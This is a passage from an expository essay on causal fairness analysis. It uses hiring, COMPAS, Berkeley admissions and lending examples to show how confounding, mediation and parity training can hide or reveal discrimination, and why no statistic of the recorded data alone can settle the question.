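The term c(1 + a²) comes from the effect of convictions, and ab is the spurious part. If we draw a, b and c uniformly between −1 and 1, we can calculate from the equations that the correlation falls between −0.01 and 0.01 only about 1% of the time, and between −0.1 and 0.1 about 10% of the time. In most of those cases c is small, so there is no large effect to hide. If parameters arose at random in this way, an auditor who made one comparison would seldom miss a strong effect.

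For any one model that satisfies faithfulness, a large enough sample will reveal the association. But the association can be arbitrarily small, so no single sample size is large enough for every such model. James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that many methods for discovering causal graphs have this limitation.

Spirtes and Jiji Zhang proposed a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, under which a strong arrow between two variables in a triangle cannot coexist with a much weaker association between them. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) examines how often random linear models violate this assumption. The assumption is of little use for checking a hiring rule, though, because it excludes the cases an auditor is worried about.

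### Systems that balance on purpose

Parameters don't always arise at random. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover pointed out that policymakers sometimes want two effects to cancel. In an example from Steel, a city improves its roads, so people drive faster, which would cause more deaths. To prevent this, the city hires just enough extra police to keep the number of deaths the same. Someone looking only at road quality and deaths might conclude that better roads have no effect on driving or deaths.

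Evolution can produce a similar balance. Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that organisms and other complex evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness, because they have mechanisms for keeping certain quantities stable. Running, for example, heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. Even an imperfect balance can mislead a researcher in the same way.

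Steel answers that the city must not only want the effects to balance but also be able to push them toward the right values, and nothing else may move them far from those values again. Weinberger instead adds the balancing process to the model. If the city's decision about how many police to hire is one of the variables, faithfulness fails only if deaths would have stayed level whatever the city had decided. This is implausible, since the city could have hired nobody. With body temperature, the two effects balance partly because researchers study only the organisms that survived. The effects would not cancel on average among all the organisms that ever lived, including those that overheated.

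Weinberger successfully defends faithfulness as a modelling assumption, but the defence relies on data about the alternatives. A researcher with records from many cities, only some of which had hired extra police, could see that better roads matter. An auditor with one employer's records sees the result of only one decision. If that employer deliberately balanced its hiring rates, the auditor has no records of unbalanced hiring to compare them with.

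### Training a model to satisfy parity

Fairness research routinely creates cases in which confounding hides an effect. When developers train a hiring model to satisfy demographic parity, they adjust it until hiring rates match across groups. Even if random parameters would rarely make the sensitive attribute's effect and the spurious part of the correlation cancel, the training procedure searches for parameters that make them add up to zero.

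The table shows what can go wrong in the pool where 40% of men and 10% of women have convictions. It compares the original hiring rule with two alternatives. Each cell gives the rate for people with a conviction, then the rate for people without one.

| Hiring rule | Men | Women | Observed rates | Rates in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6%, 20% | 1%, 5% | 5%, 11% | 3.5%, 12.5% |
| Adjusted to satisfy parity | 13.5%, 20% | 1%, 5% | 11%, 11% | 7.25%, 12.5% |
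| No penalty | 20%, 20% | 5%, 5% | 17%, 11% | 12.5%, 12.5% |

A developer can reach parity by more than doubling the hiring rate of men with convictions and changing nothing else. This reduces the penalty for a conviction but leaves much of it in place. Women with convictions are no better off, and a man still has a much better chance without a conviction than with one. The hiring rule that ignores convictions fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.65, because it appears to favour people with convictions. A developer who started from that hiring rule and enforced parity would have to introduce a penalty for convictions.

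#### The Fair Prediction Theorem

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general result of this kind, which they call the Fair Prediction Theorem. Their model has a binary sensitive attribute, an outcome, and any number of confounders and mediators. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each variable other than the sensitive attribute is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.
- The weights are random, with each one uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.
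- The developer uses the attribute, the confounders and the mediators to predict the outcome, and chooses the linear predictor with the smallest mean squared error among those that give both groups the same average prediction.

Under these assumptions, there is zero probability that the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious part of the resulting predictions are all zero. For any number of confounders and mediators, there is also some ε > 0 such that all three are within ε of zero with probability at most one quarter.

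Training a model to give equal average predictions across groups reverses the usual argument for faithfulness, which is that equal rates would be a remarkable coincidence if there were effects to cancel. The training guarantees that the separate parts of the difference between groups add up to zero, so it would be a coincidence if each part were also zero.

The proof is geometric. The unconstrained predictor has the most accurate weights. Error grows as the weights move away from these, and weights with equal error form an ellipsoid around them. Parity restricts the weights to a flat surface, and the best permitted weights are at the point where the smallest ellipsoid that reaches this surface touches it. The direct effect vanishes only if that point also lies on a second flat surface. Plečko and Bareinboim show that this happens only for a set of models with measure zero.

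For a linear predictor with an intercept, the most accurate way to achieve parity is to change only the weight on the sensitive attribute. Suppose an employer favours men by 10 percentage points and ignores convictions, and a developer trains such a predictor on its decisions, with conviction as the sensitive attribute. Men are 80% of the applicants with convictions and 40% of the others, so without a constraint people with convictions would score 4 points higher on average. To equalise the averages with the least loss of accuracy, the predictor keeps the 10-point preference for men and deducts 4 points from everyone with a conviction, a penalty the employer did not apply.

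The theorem doesn't establish that the remaining effects are large. Plečko and Bareinboim cannot calculate ε, which may be tiny, because it depends on unknown constants. One quarter has no special significance, because a small enough tolerance would make the probability as low as we like. Real hiring models are also rarely linear, and the strengths of the causes behind real hiring decisions aren't uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

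#### The COMPAS test

Plečko and Bareinboim analysed real records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The sensitive attribute was race, coded as white or non-white. They treated age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, earlier offences and the severity of the charge as mediators.

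They trained a prediction model without any fairness constraint and compared it with three methods intended to equalise predictions for the two groups. Reweighing weights the training records so that race and reoffending are no longer associated in the weighted data. The reductions method adds a parity constraint to the training. Reject-option classification leaves the trained model unchanged and applies different cut-offs to the two groups.

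All three methods substantially reduced the gap between the groups. None eliminated the direct, indirect and spurious parts, so the gap shrank at least partly because those parts offset one another.

This result agrees with the theorem and extends it to nonlinear models, but it comes from a single dataset. The estimates also depend on the assumed causal graph, including the assumption that no unrecorded confounder matters. Two of the methods used logistic regression, while the unconstrained model was a random forest, so some of the change in the separate parts may come from the switch of model and not from the fairness method.

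Plečko and Bareinboim propose replacing the parity constraint with separate constraints that set the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious part to zero. Developers need a causal graph to do this, and they may also have to decide which of these parts should be zero.

An imaginary startup hires accountants purely on their test scores. Older applicants do better on the test, and women do better than men of the same age, but women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the women who apply are younger. These two differences cancel exactly, and the startup hires men and women at the same rate. Gender has no direct effect on hiring, but its indirect effect of 14 percentage points offsets a spurious difference of the same size. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that this might be acceptable if women leave because they prefer another career, and unfair if adverse circumstances drive them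 out, but the hiring rates are the same in both cases.

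## Which causal effect counts as discrimination

An analyst with a causal graph can split a difference between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, but someone still has to decide which parts are discriminatory. In Plečko and Bareinboim's hypothetical accounting startup, the answer depended on why women leave the profession. US courts have a more general test for when a worker accuses an employer of treating them unfairly because of their race, sex or a similar characteristic.

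### Changing one characteristic and nothing else

In April 1996, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the case of Cathy Carson, a white woman whom Bethlehem Steel had dismissed during her probationary period. Carson claimed that the company had dismissed her because of her race. The trial court thought she could not make even an initial case for this, because her replacement was also white.

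The appeals court disagreed. In its opinion, published on FindLaw as *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the judges wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same". They applied this test to age, sex, religion and national origin as well. Carson still lost because she had too little evidence that race was the real reason.

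The judges illustrated the point with an employer that keeps only Black workers who rank in the top quarter of the staff and white workers who rank in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same ranking would keep. The employer could later restore the group's numbers by hiring another Black worker, but the dismissal would still be discrimination.

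Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, argued that this test isolates the direct effect. "Everything else" includes mediators, such as a person's qualifications. If these stay the same, changing the person's sex can alter the decision only directly. Sex may also affect qualifications, and qualifications certainly affect hiring, but in Pearl's view neither effect is at issue in such a lawsuit.

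### Formulas for the direct and indirect effect

Suppose we are now investigating gender discrimination in Nabi and Shpitser's hiring example, so gender becomes the sensitive attribute and conviction becomes a mediator. H(g, C(g′)) is the decision the employer would make about an applicant if it treated them as gender g and they had the criminal record they would have had as gender g′. When g and g′ are the same, we write H(g). As before, 1 stands for a man and 0 for a woman, and E is the average over all applicants.

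Total effect = E[H(1)] − E[H(0)]

Natural direct effect = E[H(1, C(0))] − E[H(0)]

Natural indirect effect = E[H(1)] − E[H(1, C(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the mixed term, E[H(1, C(0))], cancels. This term is the hiring rate if the employer treated everyone as a man but everyone had the record they would have had as a woman. Nabi and Shpitser point out that the court's test requires this mixture. To apply the test to a woman, we imagine that she is a man but keep her record the same.

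A natural direct effect differs from a controlled direct effect, for which the analyst fixes the mediator at one value for everybody. Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would take no aspirin without it. It has a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because the direct route contains no variable that an analyst could hold fixed.

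In the hiring example, the natural effects come from the table of hiring rates:

Direct = Σ_c [P(H=1 | G=1, C=c) − P(H=1 | G=0, C=c)] P(C=c | G=0)

Indirect = Σ_c P(H=1 | G=1, C=c) [P(C=c | G=1) − P(C=c | G=0)]

These formulas are valid only if no two of the three variables have an unrecorded common cause. Nabi and Shpitser's example assumes this. With real data, the assumption is usually hardest to defend for the mediator and the decision. Even if an experiment randomised the sensitive attribute, something else, such as poverty, could still influence both criminal records and hiring. An experiment also could not by itself measure the natural direct effect because, as James Robins and Sander Greenland noted in 1992, researchers would have to observe the same people both with and without the attribute.

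### The hiring table read for gender

Nabi and Shpitser did not analyse their table for discrimination by gender, so the calculations here are new. The employer hires 6.14% of men and 4.96% of women, a ratio of 0.81, which narrowly passes the four-fifths rule. Yet men are six times as likely as women to be hired among people with a conviction, and four times as likely among people without one.

The table below gives the two actual hiring rates and the two mixtures.

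| How the employer treats applicants | With men's conviction rates | With women's conviction rates |
|---|---|---|
| As men | 6.14% | 19.86% |
| As women | 1.04% | 4.96% |

If the employer treated women as it treats men and the women's records stayed the same, it would hire 19.86% of them instead of 4.96%, a direct effect of +14.9 percentage points. If these women then also had men's conviction rates, their hiring rate would fall to 6.14%, an indirect effect of −13.7 points. The two add up to a total effect of only +1.2 points.

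We can also make the changes in the opposite order. Giving women men's conviction rates lowers their hiring rate by 3.9 points, from 4.96% to 1.04%. Treating them as men then raises it by 5.1 points.

Either way, the penalty for convictions falls mostly on men, so it hides most of the employer's preference for men. This time the conviction is a mediator, so the total effect hides the preference too. When the conviction was the sensitive attribute, the total effect was enough to reveal the penalty.

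The direct effect is larger with women's conviction rates because few women have a conviction, and the employer's preference for men is 15 points among applicants without convictions but only 5 points among those with them. Out of 10,000 women, the employer hires 496 and would have hired 1,986 if it had treated them as men with the same records. Out of 10,000 men, it hires 614 and would have hired 104 if it had treated them as women with the same records. A lawyer for the women would cite the effect calculated with women's conviction rates, +14.9 points, because the court's test starts from the records the women actually have.

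*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) criticises the usual indirect effect because it depends on such a choice of reference level. Pearl interprets the indirect effect as the difference between men and women that would remain if a law kept the employer from learning anyone's gender. If the employer applied its standards for men to everybody, it would hire women at a rate 13.7 points higher than men. If it applied its standards for women to everybody, the gap would be 3.9 points. We can't determine from the records which standards it would choose.

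### Average effects that miss discrimination

The court's test concerns one person, and the court wrote in its opinion (FindLaw) that "laws against discrimination protect persons, not classes". The natural direct effect is an average over many people, so benefits to some can cancel out harm to others.

This happens at the imaginary startup that favours young men over young women but older women over older men. Plečko and Bareinboim give the probability of being hired there as:

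P(H=1) = 1/5 × (G + Z − 2GZ) + 1/6 × W

Z is 1 for an older applicant and W is 1 for an applicant with a PhD. Gender doesn't influence who has a PhD, so its whole effect is direct. Treating an applicant as a man instead of a woman changes the probability by 1/5 × (1 − 2Z), which is +20 percentage points for younger applicants, −20 for older ones and zero on average.

Women at this startup tend to be younger than men. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate that the women would be 3.6 percentage points more likely to get a job if the employer treated them as men. The model is symmetric, so the men's chances would rise by the same amount if the employer treated them as women. Both groups therefore have grounds for complaint, even though the average direct effect is zero and the employer hires men and women at equal rates. The full 20-point effect appears only within an age group.

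Measuring the effect in a narrower group can also help a defendant. In another of their examples, a company gives men a 10-point advantage unless they are highly educated. The average direct effect is 9.2 points. The company argues that it is mostly interested in highly educated people, for whom the direct effect is zero. This argument answers a complaint from a highly educated woman, but not one from anyone else.

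### The Berkeley admissions

In the hiring table, the rates are nearly equal but the direct effect is large. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of nine percentage points in favour of men but little sign of a direct effect against women. That year 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives figures for six of the majors they applied to, taken from a statistics textbook by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves.

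| Major | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

DePaul's page lists 835 male applicants for major A, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives a total of 933 applicants, which implies 825 men.

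About half of these men but only 7% of the women applied to majors A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Across the six majors, the admission rate was about 45% for men and 30% for women. To remove the influence of the choice of major, the University of Pennsylvania page applies each sex's admission rates to the mix of majors among all applicants, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women.

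The natural direct effect requires one sex's own mix of majors. With the women's choices, the men's admission rates would have produced almost exactly the same number of admissions as the women's rates did, so the direct effect is about zero. With the men's choices, it is about 7 points in favour of women. The indirect effect through choice of major is then 14 or 21 points in favour of men. (These are new calculations from the rounded percentages in the table.)

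Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each major can mislead if something unrecorded influenced both the choice of major and admission. For example, if the 108 women who applied to major A were unusually well qualified, their 82% admission rate could conceal a bias against them.

#### Is the choice of department innocent?

In the original analysis, Peter Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. They attributed the gap to screening at earlier stages of education and did not claim that women's choices were free of unfair influence.

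Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, describe Berkeley as a false positive, a case in which correlations suggested discrimination that was not there. But if a lender refuses loans to people with low incomes, and being a woman is a cause of having a low income, they want to count the resulting refusals as discrimination against women. The two causal graphs have the same shape, with gender affecting department or income, which then affects the decision. Counting only the path through income as discrimination therefore requires a moral judgement about departments and incomes that the graphs don't contain.

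There are reasonable arguments on both sides of the Berkeley case. A committee with few places has to reject most applicants, whatever their gender, and it didn't choose who applied. But teachers may have steered women away from some subjects, and the university has a say in how many places each department offers. The first argument is a good defence of a committee but a weaker one of the university as a whole.

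Plečko and Bareinboim use two hypothetical universities to show that whether a disparity counts as discrimination can depend on the causal path behind it. Both universities admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. The first ignores gender but admits 80% of applicants in the sciences and 10% in the arts, and 70% of men apply to the sciences compared with 50% of women. The second ignores the department and gives men a 14-point advantage. They expect a jury to condemn the second university for direct discrimination, but the first could argue in its defense that the gap comes from which departments men and women applied to.

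### The case for equal outcomes

Someone who objects to the first university objects to its outcomes, not to how it treats any individual. US law recognises both kinds of complaint. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and Plečko and Bareinboim identify it with the direct effect. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice, such as a test or a height requirement, harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, for instance by showing that the test measures skills the job requires.

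Demographic parity makes more sense as a measure of outcomes than of treatment. If a group gets far fewer jobs, its members have less income and influence whether the cause is an employer's prejudice, a neutral rule or some earlier injustice. An analyst who subtracts the spurious part of the gap and every permitted indirect path might report no discrimination, even though the group is just as badly off. A defender of parity could add that anyone can check hiring rates, whereas a company's experts can explain a gap away by choosing convenient confounders and mediators.

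On this view, Nabi and Shpitser's example is less alarming, because people with convictions get their share of the jobs. But nearly all of those jobs go to men, so a defender of parity who cares about women with convictions has to compare smaller groups, where the penalty appears.

Disparate impact law also requires more than a gap in outcomes. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court case on housing in Texas, under which the plaintiff has to show a causal link between a particular practice and the gap. The cause in question is the practice, not the protected characteristic. In the hiring table, men could complain about the penalty for convictions, because far more men than women lose jobs to it. The employer's preference for men largely offsets this penalty, so neither practice is visible in the overall hiring rates.

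Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that a hiring rule may use a variable associated with gender, as convictions are here, without producing a "bottom line impact", which is an association between gender and the final decisions. In Tschantz's reading, the EEOC's policy was to bring disparate impact cases only when both were present, which is stricter than the law requires. The Supreme Court rejected the bottom line as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which the judges cited in Carson's case. Under that ruling, an employer cannot justify a test that excludes too many Black candidates by promoting enough of those who pass.

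Bonchi and colleagues object more broadly to policies that aim directly at equal numbers. They argue that quotas can remove a gap without addressing its causes, while reducing the chances of qualified applicants from other groups. Their example is the medical school of the University of California at Davis, which reserved 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged applicants in the early 1970s. Supporters of such programmes might accept lower chances for other applicants, since they aim to change who becomes a doctor rather than to correct any single decision.

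### Constraining the chosen paths

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) criticises the natural indirect effect because it combines every path through a mediator, even though some of these paths may be acceptable when others are not. A path-specific effect covers only the paths that the analyst selects. Variables respond to a hypothetical change in the attribute along those paths, and to its original value along all others.

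*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) defines direct discrimination as the effect along the arrow from the attribute to the decision, and indirect discrimination as the effect along paths through "redlining attributes", which are variables that can stand in for the attribute and whose use in the decision isn't justified. Nabi and Shpitser likewise define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths, and they leave the choice of paths to people who know the field. For example, a fitness test may be a fair requirement for construction workers but not for accountants.

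Their construction agency has two mediators, the number of children an applicant has (K) and the result of a strength test (S). Gender should not influence hiring directly or through the number of children, but it may do so through strength. Using the same notation as before, we can write the disallowed effect as:

E[H(1, K(1), S(0, K(1)))] − E[H(0)]

Gender takes its new value along the direct path and the path through number of children, but keeps its old value along the path through strength. The formula Nabi and Shpitser print for this example instead isolates the strength path. This must be a mistake, because they have just called that path reasonable.

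#### Fitting a fair model

To remove a disallowed effect, Nabi and Shpitser fit a statistical model to the data in the usual way, by maximising the likelihood, but require the estimated effect to stay within chosen limits:

maximise L(data; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ estimated effect ≤ ε₂

Here α stands for the model's parameters. The result approximates a "fair world", which is the distribution closest to the real one among those where the disallowed effect is small or absent. The same method can represent affirmative action, using limits that force the effect along some permitted path to be larger than it is now.

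New applicants still come from the real world, so Nabi and Shpitser base predictions only on facts about a person whose distribution is the same in the real and fair worlds, and average over the others. If the constraint has changed the distribution of criminal records, for instance, the model averages over the records that similar people would have in the fair world instead of using the applicant's own. This preserves the guarantee of fairness but can discard much of what is known about the applicant.

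They tested the method on the COMPAS records of Black and white defendants from Broward County, predicting whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. For illustration, they treated prior convictions as a fair basis for prediction, so they disallowed only the direct effect of race. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. The constrained model had to keep this factor between 0.95 and 1.05.

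| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Constrained direct effect | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, less than leaving race out of the model did. The figures come without margins of error, so a difference of two or three points on one dataset is weak evidence.

Nabi and Shpitser also tried to assess COMPAS itself. They lacked its formula and some of its inputs, so they built an approximation from its scores. They estimated that the direct effect of being Black instead of white multiplied the odds of a high-risk prediction by 2.1, and concluded that the tool was probably "severely discriminatory". COMPAS does not use race, but the direct effect here includes every path that bypasses prior convictions, including any through family history or social status, which COMPAS does use. Someone who considered those inputs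 legitimate would have to include them as mediators before drawing the same conclusion.

#### When the constraint fails

A model can appear to satisfy the constraint and still discriminate if its equation for the outcome is wrong. In a simulation with 4,000 data points, Nabi and Shpitser started from a direct effect of about 3.0, required it to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and deliberately used the wrong type of equation for the outcome. The fitted model appeared to comply, but an estimator that does not depend on that equation put the remaining effect at 3.07, so the constraint had not reduced it. They therefore recommend estimators that stay accurate when the outcome equation is wrong, although these need correct models of other variables instead.

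The recorded data sometimes do not determine the disallowed effect, for example when an unrecorded variable influences both the mediator and the decision. Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed deleting paths from the graph until they could compute the effect. Nabi and Shpitser object that this is "redefining success", since a model that is fair in the altered graph may be unfair in reality. One of their alternatives is to constrain a larger bundle of paths whose combined effect the data do determine. This works only if all the effects in the bundle have the same sign. In the hiring table, the direct and indirect effects of gender have opposite signs, and the total effect is only 1.2 points. An auditor who took that total as an upper limit on the direct effect would miss a preference of 14.9 points.

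#### Disagreements about the graph

The choice of graph can matter more than the choice of method. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, contains US census records with people's incomes. Nabi and Shpitser disallowed both the direct effect of gender on income and the effect through marital status. Along these paths, being a man instead of a woman multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Constraining this effect reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes.

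In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) analysed the same dataset with two causal graphs. In the first, education was a confounder and working hours were a mediator. Women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. In the second graph, the confounders were native country and "relationship" (a person's role in the household), and the mediators were working hours and occupation. The gap was then 17 points, almost all of it spurious, and the direct effect was about half a point in favour of women.

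The second result depends on treating a person's role in the household as a cause of their gender, or at least as sharing a cause with it. This is hard to believe, because two of the possible roles are husband and wife. Nabi and Shpitser's graph is more plausible in this respect, because it places marital status after gender, where it can only be a mediator. An analyst who classifies a similar variable as a confounder can make most of the apparent discrimination disappear.

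## Why no statistic of the recorded data can settle the question

In the Adult dataset, two causal graphs gave very different accounts of the same income gap. Several proofs show that, in general, no statistic of the recorded data can determine which graph is right. Two different causal processes can produce exactly the same records, and any measure computed from those records then has the same value for both, even if only one involves discrimination.

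### One table, two causal stories

Sacharidis's blog post *Causality, Fairness, and Statistical Parity* replaces gender with education in Nabi and Shpitser's hiring example. An algorithm makes the hiring decisions, and E is 1 for applicants who finished high school and 0 for those who didn't. The invented probabilities give the following numbers for 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Hiring rate | Hires |
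|---|---|---|---|
| High school, with a conviction | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| High school, no conviction | 720 | 30% | 216 |
| No high school, with a conviction | 170 | 40% | 68 |
| No high school, no conviction | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 29.1% | 291 |

The algorithm hires 72 of the 250 applicants with convictions (28.8%) and 219 of the 750 without (29.2%), so demographic parity almost holds. Oddly, a conviction helps applicants who didn't finish high school, but this doesn't affect the argument.

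Suppose first that education affects convictions, perhaps because people who leave school early are more likely to get into trouble. Education is then a confounder, and the adjustment formula gives:

P(H=1 | do(C=1)) = 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.12

P(H=1 | do(C=0)) = 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.26

On this education-first story, a conviction lowers the hiring rate by 14 percentage points.

Now suppose that convictions affect education, as when a teenager is in custody and never returns to school. Education becomes a mediator, and convictions and hiring have no common cause. The rates under intervention therefore equal the observed rates, 28.8% and 29.2%, and the total effect is only −0.4 points. Sacharidis considers this conviction-first story less plausible, but the table can't rule it out. Any joint distribution of the three variables factorises in both ways:

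P(E, C, H) = P(E) P(C | E) P(H | E, C) = P(C) P(E | C) P(H | E, C)

The first product generates education before convictions, and the second reverses the order. Both equal the same table, so collecting more applicants would not help to choose between them. Assuming faithfulness would not help either, because each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and every pair is associated in the data, so neither graph needs a coincidence to fit the data.

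It might help if the employer knew when each applicant left school and when they were convicted. Real applicants would probably include some who left school first and some who were convicted first. But even complete dates would not show whether something else, such as poverty, had caused both events.

#### The direct effect in the conviction-first story

Sacharidis concludes that hiring is fair in the conviction-first story because the total effect is almost zero, but overlooks the direct effect, which we can calculate from the same table.

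Of the applicants without convictions, 96% finished high school. If they all had convictions but kept their education, the algorithm would hire 0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 5% = 6.4% of them instead of 29.2%, so the direct effect is −22.8 points. In this story, a conviction also reduces the share who finish high school from 96% to 32%. Among people with convictions, the algorithm hires 40% of those who didn't finish and only 5% of those who did, so this reduction raises the hiring rate from 6.4% to 28.8%. That is an indirect effect of +22.4 points, which nearly cancels the direct effect.

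The direct effect even changes sign if we calculate it using the education levels of people with convictions. The algorithm hires 28.8% of them but would hire only 16.4% if it treated them as having no conviction and their education stayed the same, so the direct effect is +12.4 points. It is positive because most of them didn't finish high school, and among such applicants the algorithm hires a larger share of those with convictions. An applicant with a high school education and a conviction still has good reason to complain, since the algorithm hires 5% of such people but 30% of those with the same education and no conviction.

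The algorithm treats someone with a given education and criminal record the same way in both stories. The difference between the stories is whether people's education would have been different without the conviction.

### Two lenders with the same scores

Hardt and colleagues constructed a similar pair of stories for scores that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Let A be the borrower's group, coded as 1 or −1, with half the borrowers in each group. Let Y be 1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who don't. In both stories, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay.

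In the profiling scenario, the group itself helps predict repayment. The lender also knows the borrower's financial activity, which equals Y plus random noise. The most accurate score is activity + A, so it adds a point for members of one group and deducts a point for members of the other.

In the wealth scenario, a borrower's group is related to their wealth, and repayment depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth. Many people would object to a lender who adds points for group membership but accept one who looks at wealth.

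The proof that the records are identical has two steps. Write R for the most accurate score.

1. In the wealth scenario, the probability of each outcome is P(Y=y | R=r, A=a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2yr)) by construction. In the profiling scenario, Bayes' rule combines two pieces of evidence. Group membership contributes a factor of e^(ya) and an activity level of x contributes e^(yx). Their product, e^(y(a+x)), depends only on a + x, which is the score, and this leads to the same formula. A borrower with a score of 0.5, for example, has a 73% chance of repaying in either scenario and in either group.
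2. In the profiling scenario, the scores in group a form two overlapping bell curves, centred on a + 1 for borrowers who repay and a − 1 for those who don't. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth to be exactly this mixture.

The groups are also the same size in both scenarios, so the joint distributions of group, score and repayment match. Every oblivious measure therefore gives the same result for both lenders.

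A second score satisfies equalised odds. It is activity alone in the profiling scenario and wealth − A in the wealth scenario, where subtracting A corrects for the richer group's advantage. This score also has the same joint distribution with the other variables in both scenarios. The next table shows the results of applying each measure to the score itself.

| Measure | Most accurate score | Equalised-odds score |
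|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails |
| Equalised odds | Fails | Holds |
| Equal repayment rates at each score | Holds | Fails |

The measures give different results from one another, but each gives the same result for the profiling lender as for the wealth lender. Equal repayment rates at each score are the counterpart for scores of predictive parity. They don't guarantee predictive parity once a lender uses a cut-off to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, but a test for predictive parity would also give the same result for both lenders.

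Access to the features does not solve the problem, because either scenario could have generated the same dataset. For example, both could produce columns for group (A), activity and wealth in which wealth always equals activity plus A. To choose between the scenarios, an analyst has to know what the columns mean and what process generated their values.

### A theorem about causal paths

Hardt and colleagues had no formal way to express why the two lenders deserve different judgements. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) supplied one by defining a resolving variable as a variable that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The choice of department at Berkeley is an example if we accept the committees' defence. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some causal path leads from the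 attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

Their theorem covers the most accurate predictor and the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds. No associational measure can determine in general whether either one exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if an analyst knows the whole joint distribution of the attribute, the features and the outcome, and everyone has agreed which variables are resolving.

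The proof reuses the two lenders, with wealth as the resolving variable. In the wealth scenario, the borrower's group affects the score only through wealth, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the profiling scenario, the group affects the score directly, which is unresolved discrimination. The two scenarios produce identical records, so no calculation from the records can give the right answer in both. The same argument applies to the equalised-odds score, with repayment as the resolving variable.

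The argument requires the profiling lender's score to use group and activity as separate inputs. The equations in the proof instead compute the score from a variable that contains their sum, and that variable is labelled as resolving. Taken literally, the equations would block every path from group to score. The error is easy to fix, and the fix leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

#### Does the theorem depend on a coincidence?

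Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their two graphs can produce the same distribution only if faithfulness fails. The profiling graph guarantees that group and activity are independent among borrowers with the same repayment outcome, while the wealth graph guarantees that group and repayment are independent among borrowers with the same wealth. Both patterns appear in the data, but each graph guarantees only one and can produce the other only with finely tuned parameters, so a researcher who assumed faithfulness would reject both graphs.

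They reply that such tuning arises naturally when people design predictors. This is a good reply for scores that a developer has trained to satisfy a fairness measure, because that training can make effects cancel, as training for demographic parity does. It is less convincing for human decisions that nobody has tuned. The argument from the education table holds without this reply, because both of the table's graphs satisfy faithfulness.

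### Why equalised odds and predictive parity don't escape

A measure that uses the true outcome would do no better than demographic parity, even though demographic parity ignores qualifications. Dividing each group of applicants into four counts shows why.

| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | a | c |
| Would not | b | d |

For each group, let a, b, c and d be the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Demographic parity compares (a + b) / (a + b + c + d) across the groups, equalised odds compares a / (a + c) and b / (b + d), and predictive parity compares a / (a + b). *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) lists many other measures built from the same eight counts, four for each group. If two causal stories lead to the same records, they also lead to the same eight counts, so each of these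 measures has the same value under both.

In the education example, we can add a column for who would do the job well. Whatever the column contains, the larger table still factorises with education before convictions or convictions before education. If hiring comes last and there are no unrecorded common causes, the two orders can imply different total effects, but the results for equalised odds and predictive parity are the same for both. Reporting every measure at once doesn't help, since they are all computed from the same table.

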